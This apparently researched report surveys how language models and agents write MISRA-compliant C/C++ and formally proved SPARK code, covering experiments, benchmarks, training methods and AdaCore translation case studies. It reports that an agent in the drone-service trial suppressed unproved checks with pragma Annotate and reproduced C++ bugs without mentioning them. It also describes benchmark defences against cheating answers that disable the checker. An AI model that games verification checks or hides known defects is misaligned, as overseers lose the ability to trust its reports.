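Both versions do the same thing and prevent the overflow. Each additional check written in the first style can add a violation, so asking for safety checks in the prompt raised the count. Öztop attributes the habit to the large amount of public C code that returns early on errors. Rule 15.5 is advisory, so a project may set it aside, which would cut the COBS total by half.

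The other violations also increased, from 18 to 64, so Rule 15.5 does not explain the whole difference. Many of them concern how the code declares variables and functions. For instance, PC-lint Plus reported 17 times under Rule 8.7 that a variable shared by a whole file belonged inside a function. A function that keeps its position in a shared variable can fail if an interrupt calls it again before it has finished.

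Some of the increase also comes from decoders that ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot wrote without being asked, which gave them more opportunities to break rules. Öztop found three violations of Rule 18.1 in decoders. The rule forbids pointer arithmetic that leads outside an array, so these were the violations most directly related to memory safety. Even if it breaks no rules, an unrequested decoder is a burden in a safety-critical project because somebody must review and test it.

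### Do compliant programs work?

For COBS, Claude's code had the fewest violations but the lowest pass rate, while ChatGPT's code passed every test but had five times as many violations as Claude's. Öztop calls this a compliance paradox and suggests that Claude may have prioritized the coding standard over getting the algorithm right.

The CRC16 results contradict this explanation. On that task, Claude had the most violations but passed all its tests, while GitHub Copilot had the second most violations and the lowest pass rate. There were also only three programs per task, so a gap between one pass and three would often arise by chance even if two systems were equally reliable.

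The failures may not all be errors in the algorithm. Claude's two failed programs added extra zeros to the output. The prompt named zero as the delimiter but also required an output without zeros. Öztop does not say where the extra zeros were, but if they were at the end, Claude may have encoded the data correctly and then added the packet's end marker, which a real serial link needs. One of DeepSeek's programs failed because of an error in its test code, so that failure doesn't show whether its encoder worked.

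Still, the experiment gives good reason to run functional tests alongside an analyser. GitHub Copilot's three CRC16 programs averaged only two violations, but two of them gave a wrong result until further prompts corrected them. A project that relied only on the analyser's report would have seen a few violations and missed the wrong results.

### Short instructions about common violations

*Reducing MISRA violations in LLM-generated code by 83%* tests a simple remedy on far more programs, all written in C++. It is a preprint and has not been through a journal's peer review. It covers 26 programming tasks and four models, including GPT-4.1, o3 and GPT-5, with 20 runs per condition. If each run includes every task, that makes 520 programs for each combination of model and prompt type.

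Each model first writes programs without special help, and a checker with the complete MISRA C++:2023 ruleset shows which rules the model breaks most often. The researchers then condense the long official texts of the top 3, 5 or 10 rules into brief instructions, add them to the prompt, and have the model write the programs again. Different models can receive different instructions because the rules are chosen based on each model's violations.

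Without the instructions, the models produced 23 to 29 violations per thousand lines of code. The instructions reduced this by 44% to 83%, depending on the model and the length of the list. GPT-5 and o3 had the best results, with 3.9 to 4.5 violations per thousand lines. The figure in the title is therefore the best case. All the reductions were unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers paired results with and without the instructions and checked how often random swaps within the pairs would produce an equally large difference.

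An advisory rule against the standard names of integer types, such as int, dominated the original violations. The size of an int depends on the compiler, so MISRA recommends names that include the size, such as int32_t. This violation is very common in ordinary C++ and easy to avoid once the prompt mentions it. Much of the improvement may therefore come from renaming types, which has little effect on how the program behaves on any one machine.

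Violations of rules outside the lists fell too. One possible reason is that a program with types of a stated size also has fewer accidental conversions. Another is that any mention of specific MISRA rules makes a model write more carefully.

The effect on correctness was mostly small. Significantly fewer programs passed their tests in two of the twelve combinations of four models and three rule lists: GPT-4.1 with 3 rules and o3 with 10. GPT-4.1's decline came with the shortest list, so distraction by a long list would not explain it. With twelve comparisons, one of the declines could also be due to chance.

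The preprint recommends starting with 3 or 5 rules, watching how many programs compile and pass their tests, and adding rules only while those numbers stay stable. A project still needs an analyser to find the remaining violations and produce evidence for regulators, and the preprint does not present the method as a replacement for one.

### Training a model on the analyser's verdicts

In *CertiCoder*, Gou, Yao and colleagues train models to write C that follows MISRA C:2012, rather than relying on prompt instructions, which take up space and leave the model unchanged. They use models with 3 to 14 billion parameters from Qwen2.5-Coder, a family of open models for programming. A company can run models of this size on its own computers, which matters where source code is confidential.

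The training material comes from programs that tools have already checked. The method uses the tools' results to contrast compliant and non-compliant code for specific rules. The two versions of the put function above could serve as such a contrast for Rule 15.5, because they do the same thing and differ only in their exit points.

The rule label lets a model connect the verdict that one program is better to the part of the code that caused it. Without the label, the model may learn an irrelevant difference, because two programs for the same task usually differ in dozens of ways, including names, layout and choice of algorithm.

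Training has three stages. The first, rule tuning, introduces the individual rules. In the second, supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. Gou and colleagues call this stage a cold start, presumably because the original models almost never write programs that are both compliant and correct, and need some ability to do so before further training can improve it. The third, preference optimisation, makes the better answer in a comparison more likely and the worse one less likely. Here the comparison takes account of the rule involved.

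To measure the result, Gou and colleagues built a C benchmark from problems on Codeforces, a programming competition website, and removed overlaps with the training data. They score the share of programs that comply with MISRA, the share that work correctly, and the share that do both, which they call J1. The combined score is necessary because it can't be calculated from the other two. If 60% of programs comply and 60% work, anywhere from 20% to 60% could do both. A model could also raise its compliance score by writing trivial programs that solve nothing, but those programs wouldn't count toward J1.

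J1 rose from near zero to what Gou and colleagues call "measurable" levels, and functional correctness generally stayed the same. The method also outperformed ordinary fine-tuning and SafeCoder, which trains models to write more secure code. The gain is progress from a low start, but "measurable" is a modest claim and does not mean that the trained models usually write compliant code.

The benchmark may account for part of the low start. Solutions to competition problems normally read their input and print their answer with C's standard input and output functions, which Rule 21.6 of MISRA C:2012 forbids. If the benchmark enforces that rule, an ordinary solution fails even if the rest of its code complies. Competition problems also differ from embedded work in that they involve no hardware registers or interrupts, and each solution is a single short file.

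### Repairing code that already exists

For many companies, repairing existing code is more urgent than writing new programs. Woven by Toyota's *Agentic AI for a Zero Accident Future* notes that proofs of concept, such as a module for driver assistance, often contain many violations that engineers must fix before the code enters production. Static analysers find the violations, but fixing them requires expertise in C and C++ and knowledge of hundreds of pages of guidelines. The company built MISRA Copilot with Microsoft to help with the fixes. Because this is the company's own account of its product, it is better evidence of demand than of how well the repairs work.

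In *CoCoder_Repair*, Fu, Cao and Cai (2026) selected the MISRA rules most often broken in real projects and trained a Qwen2.5-Coder model with 7 billion parameters to recognise and repair violations of them. They describe the guidelines as "MISRA C/CPP 2008", but only MISRA C++ has a 2008 edition, so the results probably do not apply directly to current MISRA C.

After supervised fine-tuning, Fu and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several answers to the same request and learns from those that score above the group's average. The scores depend partly on feedback from another AI model, which can assess whether a repair is sensible, unlike an analyser, but can also be wrong about whether the violation is gone. Fu and colleagues measured how often the trained model recognised a broken rule, repaired the violation and gave misleading guidance. They claim that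 it far outperformed models of its size and surpassed larger flagship models. The comparison covers only the selected rules, and only the small model was specially trained on them.

In *A Comparison of Static Analysis Violation Fixes*, another vendor, the analyser maker Parasoft, had GPT-4o repair violations that its analyser had reported, once with Parasoft's prompts and once through GitHub Copilot. A version of GPT-4o also judged the fixes. When Parasoft's prompts included reasoning questions, it rated their fixes better than Copilot's in 64% of cases, equal in 21% and worse in 15%. A fix rated better could still leave the violation in place or break the program. Rerunning the analyser and the program's tests would check for both.

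The best figures for repair with analyser feedback come from work outside MISRA. In *Tool-Guided Retrieval-Augmented Repair for Securing LLM-Generated C Code*, Sriram, Pradhan and Saha (2026) had small models write C programs for 5,000 tasks and then repair them in repeated rounds. The models received error messages from the compiler and warnings from CodeQL, a static analyser for security flaws. They also received results from KLEE, a tool that explores many paths through a program to find inputs that make it fail. A search of earlier repairs supplied relevant examples.

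With this feedback, the share of programs with security defects fell from 49% to 19% for CodeLlama 7B and from 35% to 15% for DeepSeek Coder 1.3B. The share of DeepSeek's programs that did not compile also fell, from 42% to 22%. Both models are small and old, and newer ones would do better even without the feedback. Like Umer's easier test, the result supports the idea that precise error messages help a model repair its code. The same might not be true of MISRA rules, many of which concern style and do not affect what the program does.

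A research project registered with NAISS, Sweden's national supercomputing infrastructure, is closer to industrial practice. It tests models on driver code for automotive chips, such as functions that parse Wi-Fi frames. It compares general instructions, prompts based on known types of security weakness, and prompts based on MISRA C guidelines.

### Why violation counts are hard to compare

Umer's five programs contain 155 violations in 314 lines, or about 490 per thousand lines. The models in *Reducing MISRA violations in LLM-generated code by 83%* produced 23 to 29 per thousand lines without special instructions. The two experiments used different models, editions of MISRA C++, and tasks, so these figures don't show how much of the almost twentyfold gap is due to the models.

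Counting violations per program penalises longer programs, which is why the unrequested decoders hurt ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot in Öztop's results. Öztop calls this measure "compliance density" but does not divide by the number of lines. Counting violations per thousand lines does not penalise length, but the result improves if the model writes more lines for the same job.

Neither measure gives the number of programs that are free of violations, which a project needs to know. In Sriram and colleagues' results for CodeLlama, the total number of CodeQL errors fell by 84%, from 15,088 to 2,463, but the share of programs with a security defect fell by 61%. A few programs with many errors can make up much of a total, as the single line of constants did in ChatGPT's checksum program.

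Including test code in the count can change how the models rank. In Umer's experiment, at least 16 of ChatGPT's 18 violations were in code that only tested the checksums, compared with 5 of DeepSeek's 13. If Umer had ignored test code, as Öztop later did, ChatGPT would have had at most 2 violations and DeepSeek 8, so DeepSeek would not have ranked first.

Analysers also differ in which guidelines they check. In 2026, Sonar's *MISRA C compliance* announced that its SonarQube analyser covered a first 36 MISRA C guidelines; the amended 2012 edition has 173. SonarQube already covered all 179 guidelines of MISRA C++:2023. An empty report from that version would therefore be much weaker evidence of compliance for C than for C++, because the C program could still break most MISRA C guidelines.

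Some guidelines also can't be checked by looking at one file. All About Industries' *Safety-critical software* explains that each MISRA C++:2023 guideline has a scope of either a single translation unit (a source file with everything it includes) or the entire system. A program in one short file gives a model few chances to break the system-wide guidelines. A large project with many files and authors gives it far more, so the low counts in these experiments probably understate the problem in such projects.

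Finally, the results depend on how a study treats programs that fail. *Reducing MISRA violations in LLM-generated code by 83%* checks only programs that compile. If new instructions make the model fail on the hardest tasks, the violation density may fall only because the remaining programs are easier. The preprint reports how many programs compile, so readers can look for this effect. Umer included a program that could not be run, and DeepSeek received the lowest violation count for it.

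Öztop describes the procedure once as an analysis of functionally correct code and once as an analysis of all files. The difference matters most for Claude, which had 3 violations on COBS and one working program. If all three programs were analysed, Claude averaged 1.0 violations, the best of the six systems. If only the working program was analysed, it contained all 3 violations, and Claude's average would be 3.0, the same as Gemini's.

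## 2026: benchmarks that score SPARK code by proof

Benchmarks for SPARK avoid some of the counting problems of the MISRA experiments, because they can score each program by whether GNATprove proves all of it. Two sets of tasks were scored this way in 2026. One belongs to ada_eval, AdaCore's open-source benchmark, which also records whether a program compiles and passes its tests. The other is 26 tasks that an Ada programmer translated from a larger benchmark for other languages. The evidence is thin, because the SPARK results cover only 19 and 26 tasks, and the people who posted them on an Ada forum had run the tests themselves.

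### Compiling, passing tests and proving

Compiling shows that a program is legal Ada but shows little about what it does. Passing tests shows that it gives the expected results for the tested inputs, while a proof covers every input that the precondition allows.

Correct code can compile and pass every test but still fail proof. AdaCore's *Loop Examples* contains a procedure whose loop runs N times and adds 1 to X each time. Its precondition ensures that the additions won't overflow, and its postcondition states that X has grown by N. GNATprove can't prove either property because the loop has no invariant. Code can also pass proof but fail a test when its contract is weaker than the tests. For example, GNATprove could prove a procedure that should double its input but triples it, while a test that expects 10 for an input of 5 would catch the error.

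The developer of *Steelman*, a model with 14 billion parameters trained for Ada, ran its newest version and Claude Opus 4.6 on the 19 SPARK tasks in ada_eval:

| | Claude Opus 4.6 | Steelman R7 |
|---|---|---|
| Compiled | 16 (84%) | 11 (58%) |
| Proved | 9 (47%) | 3 (16%) |
| Passed tests | 12 (63%) | 10 (53%) |

The two models' test results differed by only two tasks, but Opus completed three times as many proofs as Steelman. The developer attributes this lead to Opus's skill with loop invariants and ghost functions. Ten of Steelman's programs passed their tests, but at least seven of those had no complete proof. One of Steelman's three proofs was for a task where Opus's code did not compile.

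These totals don't show how many of the programs GNATprove proved also passed the tests. If a program has to compile before either check, the number for Opus is between five and nine.

Nineteen tasks are also too few for a precise success rate. If they were a random sample of similar tasks, Opus's 9 proofs out of 19 would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from 27% to 68% (the 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for proportions), and Steelman's 3 out of 19 with a rate from 6% to 38%. Because both models attempted the same tasks, it is fairer to compare them only on tasks that one proved and the other did not. Depending on how the proofs overlapped, Opus alone proved between seven and nine tasks, and Steelman alone proved between one and three. Two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about 7% to 15% of the time. Opus is probably better at proof, but the difference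 could be due to chance.

Newer models appear to do better, but no published scores confirm it. In the thread *Best LLMs for ADA (SPARK)*, a participant who runs models on ada_eval writes that the frontier models do "fantastically well", though he adds that the problems are small. Among open-weight models, he ranks GLM 5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3 highest. He gives no figures, and he describes a different setup, in which an agent runs a command after every step to check that the code compiles, has no formatting warnings, reaches SPARK Silver and passes its tests. Silver doesn't require proof of functional properties, so a high score in this setup would not be directly comparable with the 9 out of 19.

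### A model trained on code that compiles

Steelman's developer, a self-taught engineer who posts under a pseudonym, started the project because commercial models wrote plausible-looking Ada code that often did not compile. The developer trained Qwen2.5-Coder, the open model family that Gou and colleagues also trained for MISRA C, on examples generated by language models. Each example pairs a request with an Ada program, and the developer kept only those whose programs compiled with GNAT, the free Ada compiler. Before training, Qwen2.5-Coder produced code that compiled for 35.0% of the 923 prompts in the developer's own test. An early version of Steelman reached 68.6%, compared with 40.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 27.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

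The description of the newest version, *Steelman-14B-Ada v0.3* (2026), claims a far larger lead in a stricter test of 754 prompts. On the 53 prompts about SPARK, Steelman scored 79.2% and Opus 9.4%. This part of the test counts a program as successful if it compiles and does not use GNATprove to check it.

The 9.4% is probably not a good measure of Opus's ability, because the same model's code compiled on 16 of the 19 SPARK tasks in ada_eval. The strict test treats compiler warnings as errors and checks layout and capitalisation, so code can fail for harmless reasons. Steelman was trained on programs that compiled cleanly with warnings enabled, which probably gave it an advantage. Opus and GPT-5.4 also both scored zero on all 57 prompts that called for several files. Since both are strong models, this suggests a problem with the expected answer format more than an inability to write the code.

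A public set of 157 programming problems, translated into Ada, separates compiling from correctness:

| | Claude Opus 4.6 | Steelman R7 |
|---|---|---|
| Compiled | 131 (83%) | 134 (85%) |
| Compiled and gave correct results | 128 (82%) | 72 (46%) |

Nearly all of Opus's programs that compiled were also correct, but only 54% of Steelman's compiled programs were. The developer had selected training examples that compiled, and Steelman matches a much larger model in how often its programs compile.

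After running ada_eval, the developer acknowledged that the project had been scoring SPARK code "on compilation only, never running GNATprove". A forum member had earlier recommended checking the model's output with GNATprove at level 4, which the developer had called a long-term goal. According to the description of the newest version, its SPARK contracts may compile without being provable. The developer has since announced that training will include proof.

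Steelman's results fit a general pattern in which training improves what the training signal measures more than it improves related skills. The compilation rate nearly doubled from the untrained model to the early version, while the share of correct answers on the public problems rose only from 34.4% to 47.1%. Proof was not scored before the training, so the effect of training on compiled code on proof is unknown. Opus's advantage may also come largely from its size and general ability rather than from how either model learned Ada.

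### From a specification to proved code

The main standard of comparison in the forum posts about SPARK is *A benchmark for vericoding*, which researchers from the Beneficial AI Foundation and MIT published in September 2025. In vericoding, a model receives a formal specification and writes both a program and a proof that the program meets it. This is a larger task than Cramer and McIntyre gave their tool Marmaragan, which started from finished code. Of the benchmark's three languages, Dafny and Verus (a verifier for Rust) pass proof obligations to automatic solvers, as GNATprove does. In Lean, the third, the model has to write the steps of the proof itself.

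Each task contains a specification with gaps for the code and proof. The model fills the gaps, a script looks for known ways of cheating, and the language's own checker tests the proof. If either check fails, the model receives the error messages and tries again, with at most five attempts on most tasks. Between attempts, the model may rewrite its program to make the proof easier.

| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one of nine models |
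|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82.2% |
| Verus | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44.3% |
| Lean | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 26.8% |

As with Marmaragan, the headline rates are the combined ones, in the last column. The models usually had little trouble writing the program but struggled with the proofs, and longer solutions failed more often. When the researchers added a description in ordinary language to 157 Dafny tasks, the combined rate went from 87.3% to 86.6%.

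The script that detects cheating rejects answers that switch off the checker, for example by assuming something false, and the model cannot edit the specification to make it trivial. The researchers also read a random sample of successful answers. In about a quarter of them, the proof was valid but established something other than what the original task intended, because the specification was too weak (roughly 9%) or a language model had translated it badly from another language (another 15%).

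### Twenty-six tasks in SPARK

The benchmark had no SPARK tasks when a programmer who first used Ada in 1987 proposed some. The announcement on the Ada forum was titled *SPARK is now in the vericoding benchmark*, but it links to pull request 320, a proposal that the project's maintainers have to accept before the tasks become part of the benchmark. In a later thread about the results, the programmer does not mention that they accepted it. Another forum member suspected that the foundation was fake, but its researchers presented the benchmark with colleagues from MIT at a Dafny workshop in January 2026.

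The proposal contains 26 specifications translated from the Dafny set, with a model solution for each. GNATprove proves all 387 proof obligations in these solutions at level 2. A harness runs and scores each submission. It comes with deliberately bad answers that it must reject, including wrong code, syntax errors, uses of pragma Assume and code with SPARK_Mode set to Off.

The harness also fails any submission for which GNATprove generates no checks. If GNATprove never analyses the code, it reports no unproved checks, and a script that looks only for those would treat the code as fully proved. The author had made this mistake once. The announced list of rejected constructs omits pragma Annotate, which can justify an individual message without a proof, so a reader would need to inspect the harness to know whether it rejects it too.

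The author tested Qwen3-Coder, an open model with 30 billion parameters, on a desktop computer with one graphics card. Under the benchmark's usual procedure of five attempts with error messages, it solved none of the 26 tasks. According to the author, every failure had the same cause, a missing array initialisation, although the model had written a sound loop invariant in 22 of the 26. A function that copies an array and replaces negative numbers with zero illustrates the problem:

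```ada
function Without_Negatives (A : Int_Array) return Int_Array is
   Result : Int_Array (A'Range) := (others => 0);
begin
   for I in A'Range loop
      Result (I) := Integer'Max (A (I), 0);
      pragma Loop_Invariant
        (for all J in A'First .. I =>
           Result (J) = Integer'Max (A (J), 0));
   end loop;
   return Result;
end Without_Negatives;
```

The invariant states that every element up to position I is correct. Without ":= (others => 0)" in the second line, the function would still return the right array, because the loop assigns every element. But the invariant reads Result before its later elements have values. GNATprove's flow analysis normally tracks initialisation for the array as a whole, so it would report that Result might not be initialised. Filling the array with zeros first removes the message.

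A score of zero therefore came from one missing piece of SPARK knowledge, which the model failed to work out from GNATprove's messages in five attempts. The author then gave it a short prose description of the technique. With this text fixed and only one attempt per task, the model solved 19 of the 26. In a longer procedure, the author's system revised the prose after failures, but never the code, and the total rose to 25. Most of the gain came from the written instructions, since the model went from zero to 19 with fewer attempts per task. The skill files that AdaCore publishes for agents supply knowledge in a similar way.

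The score of 25 out of 26 needs several qualifications, most of which the author acknowledges. Of the six tasks solved after the first 19, four were solved with prose written for earlier work, so the new rounds of revision can explain only two. Four of the 26 tasks closely resembled ones for which the author had already developed the prose. Without them, the scores are 15 of 22 for the fixed text and 21 of 22 for the full procedure. The model solved another task, finding the position of the largest element, only after somebody had read a known correct answer, so the author did not count it. Even without these problems, 19 successes out of 26 would be consistent with a true success rate from 54% to 86%.

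The announcement also mentions that nine frontier models average 79.9% on the same tasks in Dafny. This comparison makes the 25 out of 26 look better than it is, because those models had no instructions refined for the tasks. Under the same procedure, the 30-billion-parameter model scored zero in SPARK.

### Tasks that nobody could solve

Translating the tasks also exposed errors in them. In a later thread, *A benchmark for SPARK proof work*, the same author reports four tasks with contradictory postconditions that no program could satisfy. A fifth is impossible to prove because of code that the model may not edit. In a list of scores, these tasks are indistinguishable from failures of the model.

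The later thread is hard to reconcile with the announcement. If four of the 26 tasks had impossible postconditions, no model could have solved 25 of them, and GNATprove should not have proved model solutions for all 26. The faulty tasks may belong to a wider set that the author translated, but the author describes the 25 out of 26 result as coming from a task set with known defects.

A further task, specified in *Proving a cumulative-product loop with a bounded result type*, is to compute the running product of an array. The array has at most 14 elements, each between −4 and 4, so no product can exceed 4 to the power 14, or 268,435,456, which is also the upper limit of the result type. The proof is difficult because GNATprove must show that each multiplication stays in range, which requires a bound that grows by a factor of 4 with every element. Three models of very different sizes received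 the correct invariant and wrote the correct program, but GNATprove still could not complete the proof. Another forum member eventually solved the problem by putting values in a table.

In the published results, eight of the nine frontier models solved this task in Dafny and none did in Verus or Lean. The author attributes the difference to Dafny's integers, which have no upper limit, so there is no need to prove that the product fits. This makes sense for Verus, whose users must deal with overflow, and the benchmark's researchers also name overflow as a reason for Verus's lower scores. It does not obviously explain the result for Lean, whose ordinary integers are unlimited too. The researchers suggest that models' Lean training has focused on mathematics instead of programs.

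The author recommends giving the model a known correct answer whenever every attempt at a task fails. If the proof still fails, the problem is in the task or the prover. A benchmark should also include evidence that each task has a solution, and should fix the proof level, time limit and solvers.

In *AlgoVeri*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues compare languages using 77 classical algorithms with identical contracts in Dafny, Verus and Lean. They consider results from earlier benchmarks not directly comparable because each benchmark covers very different tasks. They do not include SPARK, so there is still no controlled measurement of how much harder or easier it is for a model than Dafny.

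## March to May 2026: agents translate C and C++ and repair an old proof

Each SPARK benchmark task involved one short routine with a ready-made specification. Between March and May 2026, three AdaCore employees published accounts of agents working on larger existing programs. In one trial an agent translated parts of the C program curl into SPARK, and in another an agent translated a C++ service for drones. In the third, an agent repaired a 2019 proof that no longer passed under newer tools.

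AdaCore sells SPARK tools and support, so it benefits if readers conclude that using SPARK takes little work with agents. Each account describes a single case with no control, such as an engineer doing the same work unaided, and none names the model. The accounts are more useful for their explanations of why proofs fail than for their estimates of time saved.

### Translating curl one file at a time

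curl transfers data over the internet using HTTP and many other protocols. Mark Hermeling, head of technical marketing at AdaCore, chose it because it is a large, well-written C program with an extensive automatic test suite. His method replaces one C file at a time while the rest of the program stays in C, which works because an ordinary linker can combine compiled Ada and compiled C.

For each file, the agent works through a loop:

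1. It translates the file into Ada and writes thin wrappers through which the remaining C code can call the result.
2. It compiles the Ada code and fixes any errors and warnings.
3. It runs curl's tests on the combined program and fixes any failures.
4. It runs GNATprove, adds contracts where the proof needs them, and changes the code until it reaches SPARK Silver, the level that rules out run-time errors.
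5. It runs the tests again, because the changes made for the proof may have altered what the program does.

The translation process needs both GNATprove and tests because a typical translation error is a loop that runs one step too many or too few. If the loop runs past the end of an array, GNATprove reports it, but if it stops one element early, a test may be the only way to find the mistake. Hermeling calls a translated file behaviourally equivalent to the original if it passes the same tests, but tests alone can't show that.

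Hermeling reports nine translated units with no unproved checks. They include three hash functions, the Base64 encoder, the date parser and the code for DICT, a protocol for looking up words in dictionaries. But his diagram of curl marks the buffer queue as translated but not yet proved, and the HTTP/2 unit covers only part of the original. That leaves seven complete units and part of an eighth. curl had 179,000 lines of production code in May 2025, according to *decomplexification continued*, a post about simplifying its source. Even at 500 lines each, all nine units would be about 2.5% of that.

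Most of the finished units compute a result from their input without contacting the operating system or allocating memory. According to Hermeling, code that manipulates memory heavily or uses function pointers is hard for a model to translate without human guidance. curl uses tables of function pointers to select a protocol or an encryption library at run time. These tables are awkward for GNATprove because it reasons about a call from the called subprogram's contract, and a plain C function pointer does not show which function will be called. Code that uses network sockets, external libraries or curl's own memory routines would also need a redesign. This list is a model's prediction, based on the source code, of where translation would fail, not a record of failed attempts.

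The agent's proof summary for the DICT code shows a typical repair. The code appends text to a fixed-size buffer and must first check that the text fits. Adding the text's length to the current position and comparing the sum with the buffer's size is unsafe because the addition can overflow. The repaired version first rejects any text longer than the buffer, then compares the current position with the buffer's size minus the text's length. The first check keeps that subtraction in range.

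Calls to these routines arrive from C through the unproved wrappers, so only testing and review can show that the preconditions hold there.

Hermeling says a file of 200 to 500 lines takes 10 to 30 minutes and costs a few cents in model fees, depending on the model and the number of rounds. He estimates that curl's core, which he puts at 150,000 lines, would take weeks of continuous computing. At his rates, that many lines would take 2 to 16 days if every file were as easy as the ones he describes, but much of curl needs a redesign first. The fees also exclude the cost of the people who set up the process, review the contracts and handle the cases that the model cannot.

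### A drone service that worked but would not prove

M. Anthony Aiello, who manages AdaCore's SPARK product, tried a similar translation from C++ and described it in AdaCore's *Challenging Agentic AI with SPARK using OpenUxAS* (2026). OpenUxAS is a US Air Force research platform on which several drones make decisions together. It consists of separate services that exchange messages. AdaCore had previously rewritten some of these services in SPARK by hand. This was slow because the platform has few written requirements, so AdaCore's engineers had to work out the intended behaviour from the C++ code.

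Aiello picked the Sensor Manager, a service that nobody had translated. It calculates, among other things, how much ground a drone's sensor covers. He first had the agent build a test system that sends the same messages to the C++ service and its SPARK replacement and compares the replies. He checked the test system by running it on two copies of the C++ service.

The agent then wrote requirements for the service and derived tests from them. The tests covered 98% of the C++ code. Aiello had wanted tests based only on the requirements, as in certified software, but he had not barred the agent from reading the C++ code, and it used that code when writing the tests. The tests therefore partly confirm what the old program did, whether or not that was right.

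The agent quickly wrote the SPARK version, following a template from the project and producing about a thousand lines that compiled and linked. The comparison tests exposed a few differences, which the agent usually removed by making the SPARK code imitate an oddity of the C++ code. Aiello was pleased with the style of the code, which used good names, tightly scoped variables, and constants where possible.

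He then asked the agent to prove the code to Silver. After a long and expensive run, the agent had proved almost nothing and had used pragma Annotate to justify the failed checks. Aiello traced the failure to the structure of the code, its numeric types, floating-point arithmetic, the sine function and bugs inherited from the C++ code.

### Deep nesting

The core of the service had more than ten levels of nesting, including five loops inside one another. This made the code hard for people to read and its checks hard for the solvers to prove. For each check, GNATprove gives the solvers the facts that hold at that point in the subprogram, called the proof context. In a long, deeply nested subprogram, most of these facts are irrelevant to the check, but the solvers may still spend their time combining them. To reduce this problem, GNATprove's developers have built a range of automatic and manual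 ways to shrink the context. *Managing the Proof Context in SPARK* (Dross, Huguet and Kanig, 2026), presented at a workshop in January, describes them.

Aiello had the agent split the code into the smallest possible subprograms. One passage, for example, converted input values to the right units and limited them to a permitted range. The rest of the program needed only the final range, so the agent could move the calculation into a subprogram whose postcondition states that range. The solvers then no longer had to consider the intermediate steps in later checks.

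Many of the loops applied the same operation to each element of a collection independently. The agent moved the bodies of these loops into subprograms too. GNATprove can prove such a body once for an arbitrary element, without reasoning about earlier iterations. Proving a property of all the elements together still requires a loop invariant.

Each new subprogram also needs its own contract. Aiello considers the extra writing a small burden, because the postconditions replace assertions the long version would have needed anyway, and the preconditions show what each part of the calculation depends on.

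### Wide numeric types

The agent had copied the C++ program's general-purpose number types, such as 32-bit integers. These can hold any value that fits in the machine's representation, so GNATprove has to allow for all of them. This function adds a drone's height above the ground to the height of the terrain:

```ada
function Altitude (Terrain, Clearance : Integer) return Integer is
  (Terrain + Clearance);
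```

GNATprove can't prove that the addition stays in range, because it might not. If Terrain is 2,147,483,647, the largest 32-bit integer, and Clearance is 1, the sum overflows. No real terrain is that high, but nothing in the code excludes it. Narrower types do:

```ada
subtype Terrain_Metres   is Integer range -500 .. 9_000;
subtype Clearance_Metres is Integer range 0 .. 20_000;

function Altitude
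  (Terrain : Terrain_Metres; Clearance : Clearance_Metres) return Integer is
  (Terrain + Clearance);
```

The sum now lies between −500 and 29,000, so the overflow check is easy to prove. But every call must now be proved to pass values in range, and the program has to test any value from a sensor when it arrives.

A precondition could set the same limits, but a type applies them wherever the program uses that type. According to the proof summary for the DICT translation in curl, at least five preconditions repeat the same limit on array positions, and the agent put off adding the subtype that would have replaced them.

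The program may not contain the information needed to choose the limits. In an embedded system, engineers would normally find these limits in a document that specifies the range of every input and output. OpenUxAS had no such document, so Aiello asked the agent to work out the narrowest defensible ranges from the requirements, the message definitions and the C++ code. He says this took the proof "from impossible to possible", although the other obstacles remained.

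### Floating-point numbers and sines

Floating-point arithmetic rounds the result of each operation, so the ordinary laws of algebra do not always hold. In 32-bit floating point, for instance, 16,777,216 plus 1 is still 16,777,216. Rounding makes it harder for solvers to determine how large a result can become after several multiplications and divisions.

To make the proof succeed at level 2, Aiello had to state the range of most intermediate results in the important subprograms. Without these annotations the code still proved at level 3, which gives the solvers more time, but he preferred shorter runs and code that shows a reader why each result is safe. Extra annotations can therefore replace some of the solvers' search, and an agent can write them with little effort.

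The sine function posed a different problem, because its SPARK contract guarantees only that the result is between −1 and 1. Suppose a program divides a drone's altitude by the sine of its camera's downward angle to find the distance to the ground along the camera's line of sight. If the angle is always between 30 and 90 degrees, the sine is between 0.5 and 1 and the division is safe. But the contract's range includes zero, so GNATprove can't rule out a division by zero.

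Aiello solved a problem of this kind with an axiom, a statement that GNATprove accepts without proof. He wrote it as a ghost subprogram with a contract but no body. Its precondition limits the angle, and its postcondition gives the narrower range of the sine. GNATprove assumes the postcondition but must prove the precondition at each use, which makes the axiom safer than a bare assumption.

A comment in the code justifies the postcondition by giving the sine at both ends of the range and asserting that it only rises or only falls in between. This reasoning works from 30 to 90 degrees but would fail from 30 to 150 degrees, because the sine is 0.5 at both ends and 1 in the middle. A faulty axiom could let GNATprove prove false statements, so a person has to check every axiom. The agent introduced no axioms at first, but after its stored notes included Aiello's example, it proposed a similar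 one, which was correct.

### Bugs copied from the C++ code

The largest obstacle was a bug in the C++ program. As a sensor tilts up towards the horizon, the strip of ground it covers gets longer, and a sensor that points above the horizon covers no ground. The C++ code tested for this case incorrectly and could calculate a footprint of almost infinite or negative width. The agent had copied the error into SPARK, where no annotation could make the checks succeed.

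The comparison tests could not have exposed this bug, because they used the C++ program's answers as the standard. A version that fixed the bug would have failed them. Once Aiello suspected errors in the original, the agent helped him diagnose them, and together they set sensible limits in the SPARK version. He then marked the affected tests as expected failures.

Aiello sees this as a success for proof. Engineers who write SPARK by hand usually find such bugs while preparing the contracts, so the prover seldom catches them. The agent reproduced the bugs without mentioning them, and GNATprove could not prove the result. In an earlier, smaller demonstration, AdaCore's *How to Prove the Correctness of AI-Generated Code Using Formal Methods* (2026), proof similarly exposed mishandled corner cases in a model's binary search. But in the drone service, GNATprove's messages did not identify the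 bugs as bugs. They were mixed with many others about correct code that was hard to prove, and a person had to think to look for errors in the original.

### Two weeks of guidance and a skill file

Aiello worked with the agent part time for a couple of weeks to prove the service to Silver. He says in one place that he proved much of the code and in another that the proof was complete. He believes he progressed much faster than he would have alone, but he has no measurement to compare his progress with.

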